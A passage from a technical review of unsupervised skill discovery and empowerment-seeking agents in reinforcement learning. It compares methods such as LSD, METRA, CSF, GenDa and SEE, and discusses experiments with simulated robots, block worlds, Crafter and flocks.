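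The mutual information is $H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$. The first stage fixes $H(S)$, so the agent can no longer reduce it by staying near where it starts. The reward in the third stage is also fixed, whereas in the usual loop it changes during training.

In a simple maze, EDL learned skills that covered the whole maze, while the earlier methods never reached the right-hand side. For its first stage, EDL used State Marginal Matching, an exploration method that trains a policy to visit all states equally often. EDL also depended less on where the agent started. When the researchers moved the start from the middle of a corridor to the left end, the earlier methods learned completely different skills, while EDL's hardly changed.

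State Marginal Matching couldn't explore the maze with narrow gaps, so Campos and colleagues gave EDL a sample of states from the whole maze. The policy then got stuck behind walls, because the reward grew as the agent got closer to its target in a straight line, whether or not there was a way through. They needed another technique to get it out. The results show that EDL can turn good exploration into good skills, but finding the states is a separate problem.

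EDL maximises the same kind of information as the earlier methods, but someone has to decide which states to collect. Sampling a maze evenly means treating every square metre as equally important. In another maze, Campos and colleagues deliberately supplied states from the right-hand side only, and the skills all went there.

An even sample of a robot's states is hard to get and perhaps not useful, since most of it would be different joint angles. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found that methods designed purely for exploration didn't cover the floor even with the ant, whose state is just 29 numbers, because the agent could keep finding new combinations of position and joint angles without going far.

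### Paying for distance

Three methods, all from papers led by Seohong Park, change the objective so that larger differences earn more. The first, LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery), starts from the variational bound for codes made of real numbers. A network $\phi$ turns each state into a list of numbers of the same length as the code. If the decoder is Gaussian and guesses the code from the change in $\phi$ between the first state and the last, its log-probability is

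$$(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z-\tfrac12\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|^2+\text{const.}$$

The constant stands for terms that don't affect training on average. The first term grows as $\phi$ changes more in the direction $z$, and the second penalises the size of the change. Together they are highest when the change in $\phi$ equals $z$. Since $\phi$ can magnify a tiny difference between states until it equals $z$, the agent gains nothing by moving further.

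LSD drops the penalty and forbids the magnifying:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\|x-y\|\ \text{for all states } x,y$$

The limit on the right is a Lipschitz constraint, which means that two states can't be further apart in $\phi$ than they are in the world. Suppose the two skills from before, with codes $+1$ and $-1$, start midway between their end points. If they end a millimetre apart, each moves 0.0005 metres and can earn at most 0.0005. If they end ten metres apart, each can earn up to 5, or 10,000 times as much.

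The total reward is also the sum of $(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z$ over the steps, so the agent can receive part of it at each step. It receives nothing for standing still, whereas DIAYN rewards an agent at every step for holding a recognisable pose.

With LSD, the ant learned to travel far in almost every direction, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk and run. Both covered more ground than with any earlier method tested, including those whose decoders saw only position. With 16 numbered codes, the ant learned five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses and two flips. (The codes had to average zero. Otherwise every skill could have earned a reward by going to the same distant place.)

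LSD measures distance in whatever units the state uses, so a metre counts the same as a radian unless they are rescaled. In images, the difference between two sets of pixels may be a poor measure of how far anything moved. Even with suitable units, the largest change in state may not come from a useful skill. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested LSD on a robot arm with an object to push. The agent waved the gripper about and ignored the object, because moving the gripper was an easier way to change the state.

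The CSD method measures distance by how unusual a change currently is for the agent. It fits a Gaussian model to the steps the agent takes. For a single quantity that changes by $x$ in a step, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the distance is $(x/\sigma)^2$. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 cm for the gripper's movements and 1 mm for the object's. Moving the gripper by 1 cm then gives a distance of 0.04, while moving the object by 1 cm gives 100. As the agent gets better at pushing, the object moves more often and the distance for moving it shrinks, so the agent turns to changes that are harder to make. With this measure of distance, the agent learned to move objects in different directions without a person telling it that objects mattered.

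METRA measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. This works for images too, because the distance depends on how the environment behaves rather than how the states look.

In principle, METRA also replaces mutual information itself. Instead of the KL divergence between the joint distribution of states and codes and the one they would have if they were independent, it starts from the Wasserstein distance between the two:

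$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z)=\mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\,p(s)p(z)\big)$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. After some simplifications, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le1$$

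for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$ that are one step apart. The reward is the same as LSD's, and only the limit has changed. Each step can change $\phi$ by at most 1, so for a code of length 1, a pose that takes three steps to adopt can earn at most 3. A place 100 steps away can earn up to 100. Because $\phi$ has only a few dimensions, it has to use them for the longest journeys the world allows.

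Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. METRA covered the most ground or completed the most tasks in most of the comparisons. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot (Quadruped) and a humanoid in varied directions using $64\times64$ camera images. The floor in these tests was coloured so that the images showed where the robot was, which made learning easier.

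METRA has trouble when travel between two states is quick one way and slow the other. If an agent can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, $\phi$ can place the top and bottom at most 1 apart, so the climb earns very little reward. The simplified objective also favours skills that move in a straight line through the space of $\phi$.

Each of these distances reflects a judgement about which differences matter. LSD favours changes that are large in the units of the state, CSD favours changes the agent can't yet make easily, and METRA favours changes that take a long time. The designer no longer has to pick out particular parts of the state, but still has to choose which kind of change to favour, because information theory doesn't settle it. The gripper example shows how much the result depends on that choice.

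### Does METRA leave mutual information behind?

METRA's success suggested that skill learning would do better without mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues argue that mutual information can explain most of what METRA does.

Their first point concerns how METRA trains $\phi$. The formula limits every step, but the program enforces the limit only on average: the mean of $\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|^2$ has to stay at or below 1. After long training on the ant, the mean was 0.988, with individual steps spread around it. A contrastive lower bound on the information between codes and steps has a similar form:

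$$I(S,S';Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[v^\top z]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{v^\top z'}\big],\qquad v=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

where $z'$ is a code drawn at random. The first term is METRA's. If the codes are directions in $d$ dimensions, the second is roughly $\|v\|^2/2d$ for short steps, so it also discourages large average changes in $\phi$. With two dimensions and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 nats and the approximation gives 0.25. When the researchers trained METRA's $\phi$ with the contrastive bound instead, the ant covered as much ground as before.

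METRA rewards the policy with only the first term of the bound, which isn't itself a bound on mutual information. When Zheng and colleagues added the second term back, so that the policy maximised the full bound, the agent failed to discover skills. They call the second term "anti-exploration" and describe the reward without it as an information bottleneck, which subtracts the information that $\phi$ keeps about each step.

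The paper's own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains $\phi$ with the contrastive bound and the policy with METRA's reward. To estimate the value of an action, it predicts the total future change in $\phi$ as a vector and takes the dot product with the skill code $z$. In tests on six simulated robots and tasks, CSF and METRA performed about equally well overall, though METRA was slightly better at taking the humanoid to a goal without further training. CSF depended heavily on scoring steps by $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$, and three other ways of scoring them ruined its performance on the ant.

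These experiments are good evidence that METRA's $\phi$ doesn't need the Wasserstein distance. But they are also evidence against mutual information as the policy's objective, because the version that maximised it failed. The objective has to lose a term that penalises long moves, much like the one LSD dropped. *Can a MISL Fly?* acknowledges this change and describes METRA's policy as maximising mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

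The reward favours travel even when the limit holds only on average, probably because many small changes in $\phi$ can add up to more than one large change. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the mean squared change in $\phi$ can't exceed 1. An agent that strikes a pose in one step and then holds it can use the whole allowance on that step, changing $\phi$ by 10 and earning a total reward of 10. An agent that keeps moving in one direction can change $\phi$ by 1 at every step and earn 100. CSF therefore still favours long journeys, even though it doesn't use a distance between states.

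### Stale codes and unfamiliar places

CSF and METRA still need a lot of experience. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Jongchan Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the way these methods reuse that experience. The agent stores each journey with the code that produced it. But a code that meant "north" early in training may mean "east" later, and the agent then learns the wrong behaviour for that code from the old journey north.

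Their method, GenDa, gives each stored journey a new code, the direction in which it now points according to $\phi$:

$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|}$$

Because the labels now come from $\phi$, $\phi$ could make every journey point the same way, and the directions would always match the labels. GenDa prevents this with an extra term that pushes the directions of different journeys apart. With the new labels, the agent could learn more from each step of experience, whereas earlier methods became unstable when the researchers increased the number of updates.

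The second problem appears when the agent starts somewhere new. METRA always started its agent in the same place during training. From a new starting point, the same code produced a different path because the policy had come to rely on the agent's coordinates. GenDa therefore gives the policy a compressed observation that leaves out what $\phi$ already records. In one test with images, $\phi$ kept mainly the background colour that showed the agent's location, while the compressed observation kept the position of its body.

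To test the skills, the researchers froze them and trained a second policy to choose among them, with a reward for reaching a goal. These are the success rates, averaged over four runs:

| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
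| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |

METRA did well with the quadruped from its usual start but almost completely failed from a random one. Covering a lot of ground in training doesn't guarantee that an agent can use its skills from a different start. GenDa without the compressed observation also covered plenty of ground but struggled from random starts. With 2 million training steps instead of 10 million, the full version of GenDa still took the humanoid to its goal 73% of the time from the usual start and 77% from a random one, but its success in the hard maze fell to 14%.

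GenDa keeps METRA's preference for long journeys, which Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge hinders the small, precise movements a robot needs to handle objects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, similarly argue that distance-based methods are better suited to reaching places than to learning varied body movements. They combined a reward for exploration with one for recognisable skills. Exploration alone produced energetic movements that all looked alike, while a large weight on recognisability brought back the static poses. No fixed balance gave both exploration and recognisable skills, so they made the balance depend on the code, which let some skills be active while others stayed still.

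## What do influence-maximising agents do?

Skill learning trains an agent to use the influence it has from wherever it starts. An agent that maximises potential empowerment instead moves to states where it could have more influence. Researchers first studied such agents in worlds small enough that they could score every state. In October 2026, *Scaling Empowered Agents* extended the experiments to a survival game with far too many states to score each one.

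### Mazes, pendulums and bicycles

Klyubin and colleagues first studied the $10\times10$ maze and the open grid with a box. An agent following the five-step influence scores would move away from dead ends in the maze. In the open grid, it would move to the cells beside the box if it could both push and sense the box.

In a 2008 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues balanced a pole by dividing its motion into a finite set of states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) extended this work to systems with continuous motion.

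The first experiment used a standard test problem, a taxi on a $5\times5$ grid. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. With a horizon of three steps, the influence score was higher in central cells than in corners. Although nobody had told the agent that its job was to carry passengers, the score also rose wherever a passenger was waiting. It rose in cells up to two steps away too, because the taxi could reach the passenger and still have one step left for the pick-up. Once the passenger was in the car, the score rose in the same way around the destination.

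In the next three systems, the agent sensed all the angles and speeds, knew the equations of motion and always took the action that led to the state with the highest score.

| System | Available actions | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | Five levels of torque | 3 actions | Swung up and stayed upright |
| Bicycle at constant speed | Lean or steer to either side, or do nothing | 3 actions, each held for four simulation steps | Stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles |
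| Acrobot (a two-part gymnast on a bar, with a motor only at the hips) | Full torque either way, or "balance" | 5 actions, each held for four simulation steps | Swung up into a handstand and held it |

The pendulum's motor is about half as strong as gravity's greatest pull, so the agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth to gain energy. The pendulum took nearly the same path as it did under a controller that Jung and colleagues had optimised to get it upright as fast as possible. The bicycle stayed up because a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment, since nothing the rider does has any effect.

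These results took some tuning. For each system, the researchers looked for the shortest horizon that gave the behaviour they wanted. They also had to add noise and set its level by trial and error. With too little noise, every action sequence counts as a different outcome, so all states score close to the maximum, and with too much, the agent can't tell the outcomes apart.

The acrobot had more help, because its "balance" action came from a controller that the researchers had calculated for the handstand. Anywhere else, this action is the same as full torque in one direction, so it gives the agent an extra option only near the handstand. That probably raises the score of the state the researchers hoped the agent would reach.

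In another test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moved. It reached steady performance after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard algorithm with an explicit reward for balancing, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but then performed better. The comparison isn't quite fair to RMAX because it had to visit each cell of its grid separately, while the empowerment agent's model could generalise from one state to nearby ones.

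Jung and colleagues point out that all three systems are survival problems, in which one natural goal is to avoid getting stuck or falling. If someone wanted the pendulum to stop at a slant, an agent that seeks empowerment would still swing it upright.

### Rebuilding the world

In these systems the agent could improve its position, but it couldn't leave behind anything that another agent could use. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani tested an agent that could rebuild its surroundings. It operated in a small three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by the game Minecraft, and could carry one block at a time. It had 12 actions: four for moving, six for taking or placing a block (one for each direction), one for destroying the block it held, and one for doing nothing.

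The agent looked 15 steps ahead, which allows about 15 quadrillion action sequences. For each state it considered, it tried 1,000 random sequences in a perfect model of the world and counted how many different places it ended up in. Changes to the blocks mattered only if they affected where the agent could go.

Three agents with different bodies pursued the same objective. An agent that could step up one block dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent cleared the blocks out of its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, since it could not get out of any hole it dug. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging, so it was preserving options it never used. The climbing and flying agents each changed the world in a way that suited its own body better than the other's.

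Salge and colleagues then added lava, which kills any agent next to it and so reduces the agent's empowerment to zero. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the world, it usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and walked across. The agent only compared the states one action away, so it hadn't planned a bridge. Picking up the block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach.

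In the last experiment, lava spread across the ground from one corner. The most common response was to build a small island and stand on it. Some agents dug a hole, sealed it above them and excavated tunnels. Others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All the runs started from the same position, so the differences came from the random choice of sequences. No agent died in about 50 trials. A penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, as the researchers acknowledge, but it wouldn't have given the agent a reason to dig tunnels once it was safe.

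In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende tested similar situations with their neural estimator, which took only images as input and used a horizon of five steps. In a world with a locked door, estimated influence was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent had nine actions, including laying bricks, and it walled off a corridor in time to block the lava.

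Mohamed and Rezende also simulated a chase between two rolling balls, a predator and the agent. The agent could push itself in any direction on a flat surface, and it sensed both balls' positions and motion. If the predator caught the agent, the simulation moved the agent to a random place. The agent learned to flee, presumably because a random move erases the effect of its earlier actions. Mohamed and Rezende illustrate these behaviours with example runs and don't give success rates, so the 50 trials with lava are stronger evidence that such agents avoid death.

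### Two policies in one episode

Agents in the block world needed a perfect model, and Mohamed and Rezende's worlds were small. *Scaling Empowered Agents* replaces the count of reachable places with an estimate from learned skills. The method, called SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains a seeking policy and a skill policy together:

1. The seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps of each episode.
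2. The agent draws a random code, and the skill policy follows it for up to 300 more steps, or 900 in the survival game.
3. A decoder learns to recognise the code from the state where the skill began and a later state.
4. The decoder's score rewards the skill policy.
5. The skill policy's expected total reward from a state, averaged over eight random codes, is the estimate of that state's empowerment. This estimate rewards the seeking policy.

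The later state is on average about 100 steps away for the robots and about 20 in the game. At first, the reward for skills leaves out the term that discourages long moves, as in contrastive successor features. Without this term the reward no longer gives a lower bound on information, so the researchers bring it back gradually between 30% and 80% of the way through training. They also add noise to the robot states that the decoder receives, so that a skill can't earn reward through tiny movements.

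The designers choose which variables count as influence. The two policies still observe everything, but the decoder sees only these variables.

| World | Influence counted over | Where the seeking policy went | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a walled arena | All 42 features, including joints and a ball | Middle of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| Ant with a ball | The ball's position | Close to the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
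| Gripper with three blocks in a corner | The blocks' positions | Behind the blocks | Knocked them in different directions |

These results hold on average over five training runs, each with 128 test episodes. The two ant worlds are almost the same except for which variables count towards influence, so comparing them is a good test of how much that choice matters. The destination is weak evidence, because in the second world the ball starts in the middle of the arena and the ant starts most of the way to the middle. The skills are better evidence, since with influence limited to the ball, they moved it into 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares over the course of training.

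The researchers compared SEE with two earlier ways of seeking empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's method and Latent-GCE. In the first ant world, agents trained with either earlier method barely moved. In the world with a ball, ants trained with Latent-GCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where they should have less influence over it. In the block world, agents trained with either earlier method disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them.

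Neither method had complete public code, so the researchers wrote their own versions, which reproduced both methods' earlier results on a pendulum. Both methods measure influence through fixed action sequences, of 30 and 100 steps in these tests, while SEE uses skills that react. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of reacting from the benefit of a newer way of learning skills.

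The researchers also changed parts of SEE to find out which ones mattered. Training the two policies separately made the seeking policy unreliable. Another change was a more flexible decoder, which didn't have to compare states by subtracting one representation from another. With this decoder, the ball reached only 280 squares and the skills barely moved it. In the first ant world, it gave higher estimates of empowerment than the standard decoder, even though the ant behaved worse. A high estimate is therefore not enough to show that an agent has found a good position.

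Another variant of the decoder measured information from a particular starting state, as the definition of empowerment strictly requires. In the first ant world, this decoder overfitted to the starting states and small movements, and the seeking policy hardly went anywhere. For the robots, SEE therefore trains the decoder on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill. This works better, but the first state of a pair may already reveal the code, so the quantity is no longer exactly empowerment.

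### A survival game

The largest test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The player gathers wood, stone and other materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. It has 17 actions and sees only part of the world at a time. In this version, 1,345 numbers represent what it sees. Researchers usually measure progress by counting how many of 22 achievements a player unlocks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe.

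After a billion steps of training, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, averaged over five training runs with 128 new worlds for each. The best earlier method with only an intrinsic reward had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The SEE agent never received a reward for achievements, and its estimated empowerment also rose during training.

SEE used about 1.9 billion steps of experience in Crafter, though the official count is one billion. The decoder there follows the strict definition of empowerment, which requires trying several skills from the same state. To do this, the program copies the game at the point where the skill begins and plays on from the copy, which adds 0.9 steps for every step in the official count. An agent in the physical world couldn't copy its situation this way.

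The choice of variables also gave SEE a considerable advantage on this measure. The researchers counted only influence over the inventory, which has 12 kinds of item. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would need a skill for losing it. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for obtaining each kind of item for the first time, and another four are for placing a table, a furnace, a stone or a plant, which uses up items. An agent that learns to change its inventory in many ways will therefore unlock achievements almost by definition.

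The result still isn't trivial, because the agent had to find out how to make each item, and some items require others. But focusing on the inventory relies on a designer's judgement about what matters in the game. The researchers don't report a version of SEE that counted influence over everything the agent could see, so we can't tell how many achievements it would have unlocked without that judgement.

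The achievement count also doesn't track empowerment closely. When the researchers trained SEE entirely without the term that discourages long moves, it unlocked more than 9 achievements, but its estimates were no longer bounds on empowerment. With the term in place from the start, it unlocked far fewer. When they used the robots' version of the decoder, the empowerment estimate collapsed while the number of achievements stayed high. An exploration bonus may therefore explain much of the agent's progress in the game.

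### Tools, houses and survival

*Scaling Empowered Agents* also reports that the agents learned to use tools, build houses and survive. The evidence is strongest for tool use. The agents averaged 7 or 8 achievements per episode, which would be hard to reach without making anything, and separate results show that the seeking policy unlocks some of these achievements in its first 100 steps. In one recorded episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, the agent used different skills to make a pickaxe, build a furnace, plant a sapling or defeat an enemy. However, this sequence comes from a single training run, and the average doesn't show how often the agents did each of these things.

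The evidence that agents build houses comes from selected examples. In one run, early in training, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The researchers also show one episode from each of the other four runs in which the agent had placed objects around itself. They don't say how often agents built enclosures or whether agents were safer inside.

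A simpler explanation is that building changes the inventory, since placing a plant uses up a sapling and placing a table uses up wood. A skill of using up saplings and wood will leave plants and tables all around the agent, whether or not there are any enemies. To test whether the agents are building shelter, one could compare how often they build by day and by night, or remove the enemies and see if the building stops.

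Theory gives a stronger reason to expect the agent to survive. A dead agent can't change its inventory, so staying alive should raise its score, as it did in the block world. The examples show the agent dodging and killing zombies and skeletons. The researchers also trained an agent with a reward for every step it stayed alive, and report that it learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated. This suggests that SEE does more than reward survival indirectly. But the researchers don't give survival times for the two agents, so we don't know which lived longer.

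### When everyone seeks influence

All these agents were alone, apart from predators and monsters that didn't seek influence themselves. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Tristan Shah and colleagues, examines what happens when every agent in a group maximises its own empowerment. It treats the world as a linear channel, as in the water-filling method, and counts the other agents' actions as noise. With one other agent and a single dimension, an agent's empowerment is

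$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{g^2P}{N+h^2P'}\Big)$$

where $P'$ is the other agent's power and $h$ is how far its actions move the first agent's state. In the earlier example with $g=1$, $P=1$ and $N=0.01$, an agent on its own had 3.33 bits. If a second agent with the same power moves it half as far as it moves itself ($h=0.5$), the noise rises to 0.26 and only 1.14 bits remain.

Each agent's best way of spreading its power depends on what the others do. The method therefore repeats water-filling for one agent after another until none can gain by changing. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing at that moment.

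Shah and colleagues first joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent had a motor at its pivot, sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. When one motor was much stronger, that agent usually swung upright and stayed there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could get upright together, although each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. Neither agent's objective included the other agent, so the domination and the cooperation both came from the tendon and the motors' relative strength.

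The second test was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Each agent could also steer, and its empowerment was measured as its influence over its own heading. Without steering, the whole flock soon moved in one direction and average empowerment fell, because neighbours pull an agent back whenever it tries to turn. With steering, the flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

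An earlier experiment, by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner in 2019, had the opposite result. Their simulated agents kept as many different future views of their neighbours open as possible, and they formed an aligned flock. The two models differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the opposite results is that Charlesworth and Turner's agents counted what they could see, while Shah and colleagues' agents counted only their own heading.

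An agent can also maximise another agent's empowerment. When the right-hand pendulum did this for the left-hand one, the latter got upright even in some cases where its motor was too weak to do it alone. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues chose one agent as leader and had the other 99 maximise its empowerment. The 99 lined up with one another, and the leader headed the opposite way.

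## Influence over what: objects, features, other agents or text?

Suppose a robot arm can move its hand to any of 16 places, and one of these movements knocks over a cup. The 16 movements lead to 16 different states, so the arm has $\log_2 16=4$ bits of empowerment over the whole scene. It has 1 bit over the cup, because the cup ends up either standing or lying down. When the cup is out of reach, the arm still has 4 bits over the scene but none over the cup. An agent that maximises empowerment over the whole scene therefore has no reason to go near the cup.

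Every influence objective involves a choice of this kind. In general, the quantity to maximise is

$$I(A;\,g(S')\mid s)$$

where $g$ picks out the part of the later state that counts. It can be everything the sensors show, or only a ball or an inventory, as in *Scaling Empowered Agents*.

Researchers can measure an agent with the resulting score without training on it, train an agent on the score alone, or add the score to a task reward. Most of the experiments with objects, other agents and text also used a task reward, so they don't show what an agent would learn from influence alone.

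### Objects

In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) leave the robot's own body out of $g$, because otherwise the robot could score well just by moving itself. When they trained a robot arm to learn five skills with DIAYN, the arm moved in different ways but never touched the box in front of it. When they also rewarded influence over the box, the arm's skills included pushing the box in different directions and lifting it.

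Influence over an object comes and goes, since an arm can move a box only when it is close enough. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a score called causal action influence. For an object $j$ in state $s$, it is

$$C^j(s)=I(S'_j;A\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_a\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'_j\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s'_j\mid s)\big)\big]$$

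where $S'_j$ is the object's state one step later and the agent picks its action uniformly at random.

Suppose the arm has four possible moves and one of them pushes a block. If the block moves a quarter of the time, its causal action influence score is $H(0.25)=0.81$ bits. One-step empowerment over the block is 1 bit, because the best action distribution gives the push a probability of one half. Causal action influence is never higher than this empowerment, and it is easier to compute because it doesn't require finding the best distribution. Both are zero if the block is out of reach.

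The score depends on the agent's situation, not on the action it takes. An arm next to a block counts as having influence even if it then moves away, because another action would have moved the block.

To estimate the score, Seitzer and colleagues train a network to predict the object's next state as a Gaussian. They then compare the predictions for 64 random actions with their average. In a simulated pick-and-place task, they tested how well this picked out the moments when the arm could affect the object. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.97. A contact sensor scored 0.79, probably because the arm can be close enough to move an object before it touches it. Uncertainty about the object's next state scored 0.84. (The correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step.)

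Seitzer and colleagues also trained an arm on this score alone. After 2,000 episodes it had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. This makes sense, because nearly every movement of the arm also moves an object in its grip.

Their other experiments also rewarded the arm for bringing the object to a goal. With a well-chosen weight on the influence bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it, but too large a bonus outweighed the task reward. The score also helped when it wasn't part of the reward. In one experiment, the arm explored by choosing the action with the largest KL term, which in the example with the block is the push (2 bits, compared with 0.42 for each other move). This roughly halved the experience it needed. In another, the learning algorithm replayed high-influence episodes more often, and the arm learned 1.5 to 2.5 times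 as fast as with a standard method for choosing what to replay.

The method needs someone to divide the state into objects in advance. It also looks only one step ahead, so an arm two steps away from the object scores zero and receives no signal to move closer.

### Tools

In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi measure an agent's influence over an object several steps ahead. Their object empowerment is ordinary open-loop empowerment with a sensor that shows only the object. In a deterministic grid world, it is the logarithm of the number of places where the object could end up after those steps.

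The object is a can, which the agent has to take to a bin. The agent can push the can with its body or use a tool. A "picker" sticks to the can and carries it, while a broom only pushes it. Averaged over all states, three-step object empowerment was 0.23 bits without a tool, 0.28 with the broom and 0.52 with the picker. The averages are low because the agent is usually too far away to move the can.

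Empowerment over the whole state is worse at comparing the tools. With a horizon of one step, it gives the broom and the picker the same score whether or not the can is nearby, because the agent can move either tool to the same number of places.

Object empowerment gives the agent a reason to fetch a tool only if the horizon is long enough. With a one-step horizon, the cells next to the can score 1 bit and all the others score zero, so the agent would go straight to the can. With six steps, the cells next to the tool, a picker, score up to 4.3 bits, while those next to the can score only 3.6. From beside the picker, the agent can collect it and still have time to take the can to about 20 places.

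Rasheed and colleagues then added empowerment to the task reward, which was −1 for every step until the can reached the bin. These are the average numbers of episodes before the agent settled on the best route, over ten runs:

| Bonus | Episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 37,438 |
| Five-step empowerment over the whole state | 31,003 |
| Six-step empowerment over the can | 28,841 |

Both bonuses helped, but the difference between them is weak evidence for counting only the can, because their horizons also differ and individual runs varied by several thousand episodes. Rasheed and colleagues also point out that influence over an object may not help with a task if the agent can't move the object to the place the task requires.

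### Learned features

An agent that sees only pixels has no list of objects. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposes learning the list through control. A network turns each image into $K$ features, $f_1$ to $f_K$, and each feature has its own policy. Policy $k$ should change feature $k$ and leave the others alone, so its reward is the feature's share of the total change, or its selectivity:

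$$\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{|f_k(s')-f_k(s)|}{\sum_{j}|f_{j}(s')-f_{j}(s)|}\right]$$

If an action changes feature 1 by 0.9 and feature 2 by 0.1, the selectivity of feature 1 is 0.9. The same signal trains the policies and the features, so the features come to describe things the agent can change separately. A second objective usually trains the features to keep enough information to reconstruct the image.

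In one test, the agent saw a small square on a $12\times12$-pixel grid and could push it in four directions. The features came to match the square's horizontal and vertical position. A network trained only to reconstruct the images didn't separate the two coordinates. In another test, the agent could move two handwritten digits independently. Here selectivity was enough to recover all four coordinates, without the reconstruction objective or any task reward.

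Selectivity isn't a measure of information. An action that changes one feature by a millionth and leaves the rest untouched scores a perfect 1. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, replaced the numbered features with a vector $\phi$, which describes a change the agent tries to make. The new reward is

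$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}[A(h',h,\varphi)]}\right]$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the features before and after the agent acts, $A$ scores how well the change matches $\phi$, and $\varphi$ stands for other changes the agent might have tried. If four changes are equally likely and each outcome matches only the intended one, the reward is $\log_2(1/0.25)=2$ bits. The average reward is a lower bound on the information between $\phi$ and the resulting features. Maximising this reward therefore works much like skill learning, except that the agent also learns the features in which the skills must differ.

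In a small maze, Thomas and colleagues gave the agent two identical "up" actions and one that moved down and left at once. The method treated the two "up" actions as the same change and didn't create a separate change for the diagonal move. But training was unstable and often found only some of the possible changes. Thomas and colleagues suspect that requiring independence is too strict. For example, a waiter can't move a tray without also moving the glasses on it.

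Research on the idea continues. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on learning independently controllable variables from pixels and several recent methods that learn skills using a state divided into factors.

### The size of a change

A simpler approach is to reward an agent for changing things a lot. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, use the distance between the features of consecutive states:

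$$r_t=\frac{\|\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\|}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. Without this count, the agent could collect reward by going back and forth between two very different states. On the fourth visit, the reward is half what it was on the first.

RIDE learns $\phi$ by predicting the agent's action from the states before and after it, and by predicting the next features from the action. Some curiosity methods learn features the same way to filter out noise. RIDE doesn't train $\phi$ on the reward, because the network could then raise the reward by placing all states far apart.

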